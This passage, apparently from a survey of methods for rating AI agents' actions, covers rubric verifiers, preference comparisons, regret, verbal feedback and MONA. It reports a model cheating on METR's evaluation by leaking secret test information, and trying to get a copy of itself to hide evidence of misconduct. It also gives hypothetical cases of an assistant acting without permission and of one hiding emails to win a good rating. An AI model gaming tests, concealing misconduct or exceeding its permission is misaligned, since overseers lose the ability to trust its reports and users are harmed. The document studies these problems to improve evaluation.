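and a run passes if it scores at least 0.8. Only items that apply count because some requirements depend on what the agent finds. One task asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, or for a report that no such flight exists. An agent earned 2 out of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 out of 7 for establishing that there were flights, and 1 out of 4 for the seat price, which makes 10/13, or 0.77. Without any flights, the last item would have dropped out and the same work would have scored 9/9. This is the treatment that Vranas gives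 to conditional instructions, which are neither satisfied nor violated when their condition doesn't hold.

The rubric can also include too much. Another task was to find a concert in Nashville and some songs by the performers. An early rubric included ticket prices and links that the user hadn't requested, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. Without those items, the agent earned 5 out of 6, or 0.83, and passed.

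For the outcome rating, the verifier instead decides, yes or no, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume users will forgive small things, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not a warranty they never asked for or a claim the agent made up.

The two ratings are meant to differ when something outside the agent's control stops it from finishing the task. If the agent finds the right product but it has sold out, or the agent reaches a login page it has no password for, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. If the airline's website is down, training on the outcome rating alone would teach the assistant that it had handled the cancellation badly, while the process rating alone wouldn't show that the user still has two bookings.

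An agent's measured success rate can differ greatly depending on whether its process or its outcome is rated. On WebTailBench, a collection of web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of the time on process and 39.9% on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues treat the consequences of a mistake differently from Fan and colleagues. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier deducts points only for the wrong name, while Fan and colleagues' rule would also give the lookup −1.

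Each choice suits a different use. Counting one mistake several times would mislead a developer who wants to know which skills an agent lacks, because this agent can evidently look up someone's wealth. But if the labels are used as rewards for single steps, giving the lookup +1 rewards work that could only lead to a wrong answer. In the booking example, most people would want the cancellation of B to count against the assistant, even though it followed sensibly from the misread fare rules, because the cancellation is what cost the user money.

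### How far the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with human raters on two sets of trajectories from a small web agent, and also tested two older model raters. Their own experts labelled 140 of the trajectories, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106.

| Rater | Kappa on outcomes, 140 runs | Failed runs it passed | Kappa on outcomes, 106 runs | Failed runs it passed |
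|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

The Universal Verifier very rarely passes a failed run, which is useful in a training signal, but its strictness also leads it to reject about a third of successful runs. Its process ratings agreed somewhat less well with people's, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.43. A newer model explains only part of its lead over older methods, because those methods still lagged behind when Rosset and colleagues ran them on GPT-5.2.

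Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this depends on when people gave their ratings. The 0.58 uses labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Before they read these, the verifier's kappa with them was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had called successful. The conclusion is better supported for process ratings, where the verifier's blind kappa of 0.43 is within the range of 0.36 to 0.45 for pairs of people.

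The annotators changed 34 of their outcome ratings after reading the verdict, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to the machine's verdict because it sounded confident, but they had probably also missed real mistakes. One annotator described an agent that applied all the right filters to find the cheapest used Porsche, then chose one even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. Another agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show a new group the evidence for and against each disputed verdict without revealing which side came from the machine.

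In He and colleagues' study, GPT-5 decided whether an agent had completed a task, using a method close to WebVoyager's. Even with GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge passed 10% of failed runs in one of Rosset and colleagues' sets and 28% in the other, so He and colleagues' success rates may be too high. They used the same judge for all the training methods, though, which makes the order of the methods more trustworthy than the percentages.

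### Requirements that the user never states

A rubric that lists only what the user asked for will miss what the user took for granted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, used a simulated iPhone to test agents on 205 cases with such unstated requirements. In one kind of task, the user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the rubric requires the agent to check that a backup exists before it deletes anything.

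Each requirement is pass or fail and is about something specific, such as whether the agent checked the backup service before its first deletion. The main score is the share of cases in which the agent meets every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, did this in 48.3% of cases, although it met 72.7% of the requirements in an average case.

That gap shows how much depends on how a developer combines the answers. In another case, two people want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earbuds, send the full sound to both sides, centre the balance and keep the podcast playing. An agent that forgets the second requirement meets three of the four and scores 0.75, though each person may hear only part of the recording. If the unstated requirement were a backup, an agent that skipped it could get the same score after losing the only copy of someone's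 work.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made the cases harder until a leading model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the 48.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents fail on ordinary requests. Newer models may also do better. GPT-5.2 judged whether agents had met the requirements, and the paper describes GPT-5.2's agreement with people as high but gives no figure.

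Its more lasting contribution is to show that users rarely spell out the limits of the permission they give. Someone who says "delete old documents" has allowed the agent to delete something, but not the only copy of a project they are still working on. No model passed more than half of the 56 cases about severe and irreversible harm. The agents could look around the phone but couldn't ask the user anything, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wanted to imitate tasks that run in the background. In many of these cases, a short question would be the best action, and a rating scheme that excludes questions can't reward an agent for knowing when to ask.

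### When the rule about means decides the result

Even when a program can check the outcome an agent is rated on, someone has to decide how to treat a correct result reached by forbidden means. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on that decision.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, ranging from a few minutes to a full day of human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

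METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run on the same software.

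There are three obvious ways to score such runs. The middle column of the table shows how each would work on an invented task that an agent attempts ten times. The agent succeeds honestly in four runs, fails honestly in three, and cheats and gets the right result in the other three.

| Scoring rule | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating is a failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
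| Leave out runs with cheating | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Cheating is a success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

In the example, the same actions put the agent below the 50% mark under one rule and above it under the others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer notes that the low figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the high one is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

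METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but this can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

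METR also says that the amount of cheating can depend on how the task instructions are worded. Raters therefore have to consider what the agent was allowed to do as well as whether it was honest. An agent that reads a hidden file has broken a rule if the instructions forbid it. If the instructions don't mention it, raters have to decide what a reasonable person would have understood, much as they do with the deleted documents.

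### Permission as a separate rating

The methods that account for whether an action was permitted usually combine that judgment with another one. Fan and colleagues count a broken rule as one kind of bad step. Under its standard rule, METR scores success by forbidden means as failure, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that couldn't do the task from one that did it improperly. The grader used by He and colleagues doesn't assess permission.

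Rosset and colleagues come closest to a separate rating. They define a critical point as a transaction that the agent shouldn't complete without the user's permission. An agent that correctly stops there passes on both process and outcome, even though it hasn't bought or booked anything. Completing the transaction without permission is an error, and so is stopping when the user had already said to go ahead. The verifier found no such errors in five of six combinations of agent and task set, and about seven per thousand runs in the sixth. The figures for agreement with people are therefore very weak evidence of whether the verifier can judge permission.

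Its treatment of unclear requests also leaves a gap. An agent that fills in missing details without asking loses process points only if this leads to errors, and fails on outcome only if the result isn't what the user wanted. An agent that correctly guesses which booking to cancel can therefore pass on both.

A separate permission rating would ask whether someone entitled to decide had allowed this action before the agent took it. The rater would look for the answer in the user's messages, the operator's rules and the task instructions, and wouldn't need to know how things turned out. Applied to the two bookings, it gives answers that the other ratings don't:

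| What the assistant does | Process | Outcome | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which booking to cancel, cancels A as the user wishes, and the refund arrives | Good | Success | Given |
| Asks, then finds the airline's site down and says so | Good | Failure | Given, but the assistant couldn't act on it |
| Reads the fare rules and cancels A without asking. The refund arrives, and the user doesn't mind | Good | Success | Not given |
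| Has clear instructions to cancel A, but stops at the last page to ask again | Poor | Failure | Given, but the assistant didn't act on it |

Only the permission column shows what is wrong with the unrequested cancellation. The user happened not to mind, but the next user may need the earlier flight. If training rewards this run in full, the assistant learns to act before asking and rely on the user not minding.

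A rating of whether the agent stayed within its permission can't replace the other ratings. An agent that does nothing never oversteps, just as a model that always answers "No comment" never says anything false. Raters should also be able to answer "unclear", because many requests are ambiguous about what the agent may do. An agent that asks in those cases should get credit.

If the rating is used as a reward, it makes sense to give nothing for an action that lacked permission, however well it worked. If it is used to measure ability, it is more informative to publish the shares of honest successes, successes by forbidden means and failures separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question.

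Rewarding permission has its own risk, because a rater can penalize only the violations it notices. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, and said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct. Those models might have stopped breaking the rules or learned to avoid being caught. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. According to METR, evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from an ordinary evaluation before release, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

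## Comparisons, grades and written comments as ways to rate actions

Raters may judge, for example, whether an action helped or whether the user had allowed it. They can give their answer by choosing between two actions, grading one on a scale, suggesting a better one or writing a comment. Each format gives developers different information, even when the raters' opinions are the same.

### Choosing between two clips

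*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made comparisons of short clips popular. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them a score. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one "in which better things happen". Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

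The researchers chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when giving scores. They also tested both formats with a program that gave perfect answers based on the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither format was consistently better. So on some tasks, comparisons can have an advantage even when the rater never makes a mistake.

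Contractors who didn't want to choose between two clips could click "tie" or "can't tell". Training on a tie moves the two clips' scores closer together, while "can't tell" has no effect on training. The penalty for a tie is 0.69 when the reward model scores the clips equally and 1.13 when the scores differ by 2.

The difference matters when raters lack information. Suppose a rater compares cancelling booking A with cancelling booking B but hasn't seen the fare rules. Choosing "tie" would train the reward model to rate the two cancellations as equally good, even though one may lose the user's money.

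The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips had shown only a few kinds of behaviour, so the reward model was unreliable once the agent began to play differently.

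### Two views of what a comparison measures

The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The reward model made a similar assumption. It gave each step a reward, added up the rewards within a clip, and put the totals into the usual comparison formula. This total is the segment's partial return:

partial return = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

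P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(partial return_1 − partial return_2)))

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't choose between clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another clip, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash hasn't happened yet in the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

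Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best the agent could have done. Let V be the largest total reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. If actions have predictable results, then:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret_2 − regret_1)))

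Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the highest total reward it can get from there is 10 − 5 = 5. One segment shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away.

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Steps left at the end | 3 | 7 |
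| V(end) | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Regret | 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0 | 5 − (−2 + 3) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the first formula predicts that raters will split 50–50. The regrets differ by 4, so the second predicts that about 98% will choose the segment that approaches the goal.

When luck affects the result, Knox and colleagues use expected values. The regret of an action is then V minus the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and makes the best choices afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins, although its partial return includes the prize.

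The two views agree about complete runs that start in the same place, as long as luck plays no part. Such runs have the same V(start), and their V(end) is zero because there is nothing left to earn. The difference therefore matters most when raters judge single steps or unfinished runs, as they often do with agents. For example, an assistant that asks which booking to cancel hasn't recovered any money yet, and neither has one that looks up the same bookings again. The two actions have equal partial returns if they take the same time, but asking has less regret if the assistant needs the answer.

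### What people preferred

To compare the two views, Knox and colleagues had people rate the driving of a delivery van in a simple game played on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of driving segments. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

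They scored each formula by its average penalty when predicting choices they hadn't used to adjust it. Lower scores are better.

| Prediction | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Always 50–50 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret formula predicted people's choices better than the partial return formula, but neither did very well. The regret formula's penalty of 0.57 is what it would get by giving each actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Both penalties are high partly because no formula can get below 0.69 on a pair that someone marked as the same.

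A separate check gives clearer evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more. Knox and colleagues had enough data to test two such differences, and the correlation was at least 0.3 for both.

There was an early hint of this in a 2017 experiment with the racing game Enduro. Agents score by passing cars, but they rarely pass any by playing randomly. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even though they had been told to judge what happened in the clip. The agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's own score.

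Assuming regret also worked better for training in the delivery game. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, it produced a van that drove nearly as well as possible more often than assuming partial return did. With about 180 or more, both assumptions always produced such a van. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return method, which did worse than random driving without that data.

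The participants had learned exactly what each event was worth, which people rating an assistant usually haven't. They could also see the whole map. To judge regret, a rater has to recognize the best available choice, and Knox and colleagues expect people to be worse at this in areas where they have less expertise. Someone who doesn't know that the airline refunds duplicate bookings by phone won't realize that an assistant had a better option than canceling online and losing the money. The 2022 results support regret as a description of how informed raters judge, but it may describe uninformed raters less well.

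### What comparisons can't reveal

The choice between the two views affects what a developer can learn even from unlimited comparisons. In the example of the agent five steps from its goal, if each step earned 1 instead of costing 1, both segments would have a partial return of 2, and the first formula would still predict a 50–50 split. Adding the same amount to every step never changes the formula's predictions for segments of equal length. But the task would be different, because an agent that wandered forever would collect unlimited reward, while one that reached the goal would stop earning. So if people chose by partial return, their comparisons couldn't show whether the agent should finish.

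If people chose by regret, their comparisons could reveal the change, because it makes different actions best and would change people's choices. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always contain enough information to work out which behaviour is best. They also suggest that the problem with partial return may partly explain why researchers often make every run the same length, as in the 2017 experiments.

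In another of their proofs, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent rater who compares results will rank winning above the safe option and losing below it in both cases, so the comparisons don't show whether the agent should gamble. Less consistent raters would reveal more, because how often they choose one result over another gives some idea of how much better it is.

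### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers usually fit reward models with the partial-return formula, even though people may choose by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that, if they do, the fitted score approximates an action's optimal advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2.

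If the scores were exact, an agent that used them as rewards and maximized their total would still go straight to the goal. It would also learn faster than from the true reward, because each score already reflects the long-term effects of an action. In simulations, agents learned faster this way even from scores fitted to comparisons. This may explain why the usual method works so well despite its doubtful assumption.

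The harm comes from errors in fitting. Comparisons don't determine where zero is, so every score might come out too high or too low by the same amount:

| | Step towards the goal | Step away | One step away and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Every score 1.5 too high | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Every score 1 too low | −1 | −3 | −4 |

When the scores are too high, the agent gains 1 each time it steps away and back, and it can repeat this forever, so it has no reason to reach the goal. When they are too low, the agent loses reward at every step, so it tries to finish as soon as possible. That suits this task, but would be wrong for one the agent should keep doing, such as driving alongside other cars.

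In all three rows, a step towards the goal scores higher than a step away. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would therefore be unaffected, and Knox and colleagues recommend this approach when choices are based on regret. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, this agent performed differently from one that maximized the total score. In 73 of those 75, the better agent could be correctly predicted from whether going round in circles raised the total score. The simulated raters followed the regret formula exactly, so the experiment tests the consequences of the theory but gives no evidence about how people choose.

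Developers can reduce the problem by including segments that continue past the end of a task, where nothing more happens and every step is worth 0. In the simulations, this moved the best action's score closer to 0 but didn't hold it at 0.

Knox and colleagues also use their argument to reinterpret chatbot training. Developers usually treat each reply as a complete task, although the conversation may go on. Choosing the highest-scoring reply would be short-sighted if the scores were ordinary rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages, which already account for what a reply makes possible later. A question such as "Which booking would you like me to cancel?" can then deserve a high score although it achieves nothing by itself. This is a plausible account of why the method works, but Knox and colleagues didn't collect data on how people compare chatbot replies.

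### Absolute grades

Unlike a comparison, separate grades can show that two actions were both mistakes. In rating-based reinforcement learning, a method published in 2024, people assign single segments to one of several ordered classes, such as "bad", "acceptable" and "good". Training then fits rewards so that each segment's total falls in the range for its class. The three labels that Fan and colleagues used for steps are also grades of this kind.

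Grades can yield a lot of information for the effort. If raters sort 100 segments evenly into five classes, they also order 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. With 100 comparisons, they would directly order only 100 pairs.

But grades are only useful if raters apply them consistently, which the 2017 researchers found harder than comparing. One rater may call a segment "acceptable" that another calls "good", and a rater's standards may change over a long session. Segments of different quality can also get the same grade. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated grades from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of returns into ten equal parts. If the returns ran from 0 to 1,000, segments that earned 310 and 390 would get the same grade, although a comparison could easily separate them.

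### Suggesting a better action

Comparisons and grades can only cover actions the agent has already produced. If an assistant proposes cancelling A or B, a rater who thinks it should ask the user first can't express this by choosing between them. The rater could add the missing option by suggesting an action, but thinking of a good action may be harder than recognizing one.

*How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) measured how much harder this is for language models. Li and Zhong used games and simulated tasks where they could work out, at least approximately, the best action in each situation. The model rating the actions had to say which of two was better (had the smaller regret), say whether one action was the best available (had zero regret), or name the best action itself.

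The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 70B, then for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering.

| Task | Which of two is better? | Is this the best action? | Name the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past a cliff | 77, 100 | 73, 98 | 73, 100 |
| Find a key and open a door | 75, 98 | 75, 100 | 44, 99 |
| Cross four rooms | 66, 75 | 69, 81 | 42, 78 |
| Do household jobs, described in text | 67, 83 | 74, 76 | 83, 83 |
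| Make tools and find a diamond | 51, 89 | 85, 91 | 61, 78 |
| Lift an object with a robot arm | 67, 56 | 50, 46 | 0, 0 |

Li and Zhong conclude that comparisons and yes-or-no answers are generally easier to get right, especially for models that don't reason at length. R1 was often about as accurate when naming the best action as it was in those two formats.

The percentages exaggerate the difference, because a guess is more likely to be right in some formats than in others. In the door task, the agent has five possible actions. If only one is best, a random suggestion is right 20% of the time, while a rater that always answers "no" when asked whether an action is the best one is right 80% of the time. Llama's 44% for suggestions would then be well above guessing, and its 75% for yes-or-no answers slightly worse than always saying no. For the diamond task, its comparisons were no better than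 guessing, but it named a best action 61% of the time. Comparing each format's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing would help developers who choose a format by accuracy.

Whether a model receives text or a picture can matter more than the type of answer it is asked to give. Models that read a text description of the robot arm's position did poorly in every answer format. Models that saw a picture reached 82% on comparisons, although they never named the best movement. Li and Zhong also asked models to correct the arm's movement, and no model got more than 12% of the corrections right.

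Some mistakes arose because the rater and the researchers defined "best" differently. In the cliff task, the researchers defined the best action as the one that led to the goal in the fewest steps, but R1 sometimes rejected it because it went too close to the edge. That is a sensible concern if the agent might slip. Changing the rating format wouldn't resolve this difference.

### Which format trains better agents

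A format that raters find easy may still be a poor teacher. Metz and colleagues trained agents on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. They had access to the true reward and to expert agents, so they could produce thousands of examples of each kind:

| Feedback | What the simulated rater provides | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | A number from 1 to 10 for a segment | Predict the number |
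| Comparison | The better of two segments | Score it above the other |
| Demonstration | An expert's segment | Score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a segment | Score it above the original |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions | Predict the value |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups | Score it above the other |

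All six types of feedback could train useful agents, and some matched the expert agents in three environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results. Demonstrations did best for a swimming robot, but learned rewards were much less effective than the true reward for both that robot and a four-legged one.

The success of descriptions is probably weak evidence of how well they would work with human raters. The simulated rater gave the reward model the average true reward for each group, almost as if a person knew the exact value of every kind of situation. It also described single moments, whereas the other feedback usually covered up to 50 steps. Similarly, the corrections came from expert agents, and Metz and colleagues kept only those that improved the result. The experiment shows how much a reward model can learn from each format when the feedback is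 very good. To choose a format for human raters, a developer would also need to know how often people make mistakes in it and how long each answer takes.

Training also used only part of a rater's correction. If someone replaces "cancel B" with "ask which booking to cancel", the reward model learns that asking is better than cancelling B. It doesn't learn whether the rater objected to choosing B or to acting without permission, which the rater would have to explain.

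### What a number leaves out of a comment

Suppose one rater writes to an assistant, "You cancelled the right booking, but you should have asked first," and another writes to a different assistant, "You asked first, but then cancelled the wrong booking." Both raters might give a grade of 5 out of 10. Unlike the grades, the comments show that the first assistant needs to learn to ask and the second needs to learn to follow the answer.

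*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reducing comments to numbers loses information. The comment "good start, but inefficient" identifies something to keep and something to change, but a score of 0.6 for that comment could equally describe efficient code that gives the wrong answer. The paper adds that some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Scores are also hard to compare between tasks, because an easy maths problem earns praise much more readily than a difficult programming problem.

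Separate ratings for permission and correctness would solve part of this, but the developer has to think of the questions in advance. A rater who writes a comment can mention that the cancellation also removed the user's return flight, even if nobody asked about that.

A written comment can help a model without any training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use such comments, gives the example of telling a model that step 3 of its answer contains an error and how to fix it. The model can correct that answer, but it will be no better at the next problem unless someone stores the comment or trains the model on it. The training methods in the survey range from keeping the whole comment to reducing it to a single number.

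Keeping the whole comment also keeps any mistakes in it. Tayal and colleagues report that models get worse at correcting themselves when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticizes. An accurate message can also mislead a model if the model gets the cause of the message wrong. For example, an assistant that reads "cancellation failed" might try to cancel the other booking when the website was down.

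### Training on the comments themselves

Luo and colleagues train a model to connect comments with the kinds of answers that receive them. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A rater writes a comment on the answer.
3. The researchers put the comment before the question and train the model to produce the same answer.
4. When someone later uses the model, they put a favourable comment before the question.

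The model therefore learns from both good and bad answers. Suppose it has seen many answers with the comment "correct but wordy" and many with "concise but wrong". Given the comment "correct and concise", it may be able to combine what it has learned and write an answer that is both, even if few training answers had that comment.

The mathematics is Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

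For example, suppose a model gives answer X 10% of the time and answer Y 90% of the time. Raters call X "correct and concise" 80% of the time and Y 5% of the time. The probability that the model gives X and raters make that comment is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For Y, it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given that comment, an ideally trained model would choose X with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

In a further round of training, the researchers give the model new questions along with a favourable comment, such as "correct and concise", and the rater comments on its answers. The researchers then train the model on each answer paired with the rater's comment instead of the original one. If the rater wrote "incoherent", the answer becomes an example of incoherence.

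Luo and colleagues tested the method on maths and general reasoning, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano played the rater and wrote both comments and numerical scores. Other versions of the model learned from correct answers only, or from the scores using a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests:

| Training | Accuracy |
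|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% |
| Comments, without the further round | 28.8% |
| Numerical scores (GRPO) | 38.4% |
| Comments, with the further round | 38.7% |

On general reasoning, the comment method averaged 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used numbers. The difference is too small to show that comments work better, but the results suggest that a model can learn about as much from a written comment as from a score.

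Even that conclusion depends on the settings. The comment method reached 35.3% with the default settings for Luo and colleagues' follow-up tests, and 38.7% when they changed how many questions the model answered between updates. Besides using comments, the researchers prepared the first round by checking which answers were correct and choosing one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. They then used numerical scores to find the favourable comments. A developer whose task has no checkable answers would need another way to choose the answers and find the favourable comments.

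The model learned to use the comments. On one maths test, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a very unfavourable one. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code, compared with 22.7% for the favourable comment. An agent trained this way on its own actions might learn to repeat harmful ones when a comment described them, so a developer would have to control which comments it received.

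In the follow-up tests, casual comments in the style of ordinary users worked nearly as well as comments in a reviewer's style, with accuracy 2.5 points lower at 32.8%. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, and real users may be less consistent or simply wrong. When Luo and colleagues used similar brief comments in an older method that trains a model to write critiques, accuracy fell to 9.1%, far below where the model had started.

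Comments about length made the further round of training unstable. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, the rater praised them for being concise, and training made the next answers shorter still. Training stabilized after the researchers removed comments about length. Luo and colleagues didn't test the method on agents, but praise for speed could have a similar effect. An assistant that aimed for "done quickly, without bothering me" might ask fewer questions each round, until it stopped checking which booking the user wanted to keep.

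## Rating an action by its expected or its actual results

A rater can judge an action as soon as the agent takes it, by whether it looks wise, or wait and judge it by its results. Waiting often changes the rating, even when the same rater answers the same question.

### Luck, delay and hidden side effects

In the case of the two bookings, suppose again that only A is refundable.

| What happens | Judged beforehand | Judged by results |
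|---|---|---|
| The assistant cancels A without reading the fare rules, and the refund arrives | Unwise | Good |
| The assistant reads the rules and cancels A, but the airline goes bankrupt before it pays | Wise | Bad |
| The assistant reads the rules and cancels A, and the refund takes six weeks | Wise | Bad after one week, good after seven |
| The assistant reads the rules and cancels A, which also cancels a return flight. The user finds out at the airport | Wise, unless the rater knows about the return flight | Good until the user reaches the airport |

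Luck tends to average out over many conversations, so training on results would still favour an assistant that reads the fare rules over one that guesses. The one that guesses will cancel the refundable booking in about 50 of 100 conversations, while the one that reads the rules might do so in 95. Rare disasters are harder to learn about from results. If an action goes badly wrong once in 1,000 times, 100 trials have about a 90% chance of showing no problem, but a rater who understands the danger can object the first time.

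More data doesn't help when an action's results are delayed or its side effects are hidden. If raters always judge the action before the user reaches the airport, every action that lost the user a return flight will look like a success.

Waiting longer before rating an action can help. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots gave better advice when the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. But waiting also gives an agent more opportunity to influence what the rater sees. For example, an assistant could set up a filter that hides the airline's emails, then cancel whichever booking takes fewer clicks. The user never reads that the airline refused the refund, and gives the assistant a good rating.

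### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose actions by how a person would rate them. He calls the agent Arthur and the person Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur has no separate goal, such as winning a game or making money.

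This gives up some performance. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if a move Hugh doesn't understand would win. But Christiano expects design mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it energetically and have a reason to hide the problem.

Christiano also shows how a rater who knows too much can mislead an agent. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Ratings that reflect the stakes can prevent this. For example, if Hugh gave the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge was sound, Arthur would take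 the detour. Rewarding whatever turned out best in hindsight can teach an agent to take bad risks for the same reason.

Christiano allowed some hindsight. In one version of his proposal, Hugh can rate actions that Arthur took earlier. Later work was stricter about hindsight.

### How MONA assigns credit

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, turns the idea into a training method. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour by combining steps that wouldn't have been enough on their own. The email filter is an example, since hiding the messages only increases the reward if the assistant then cancels the wrong booking.

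MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It trains an agent as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward, such as a point for completing part of the task.
3. A rater estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This estimate is the approval.
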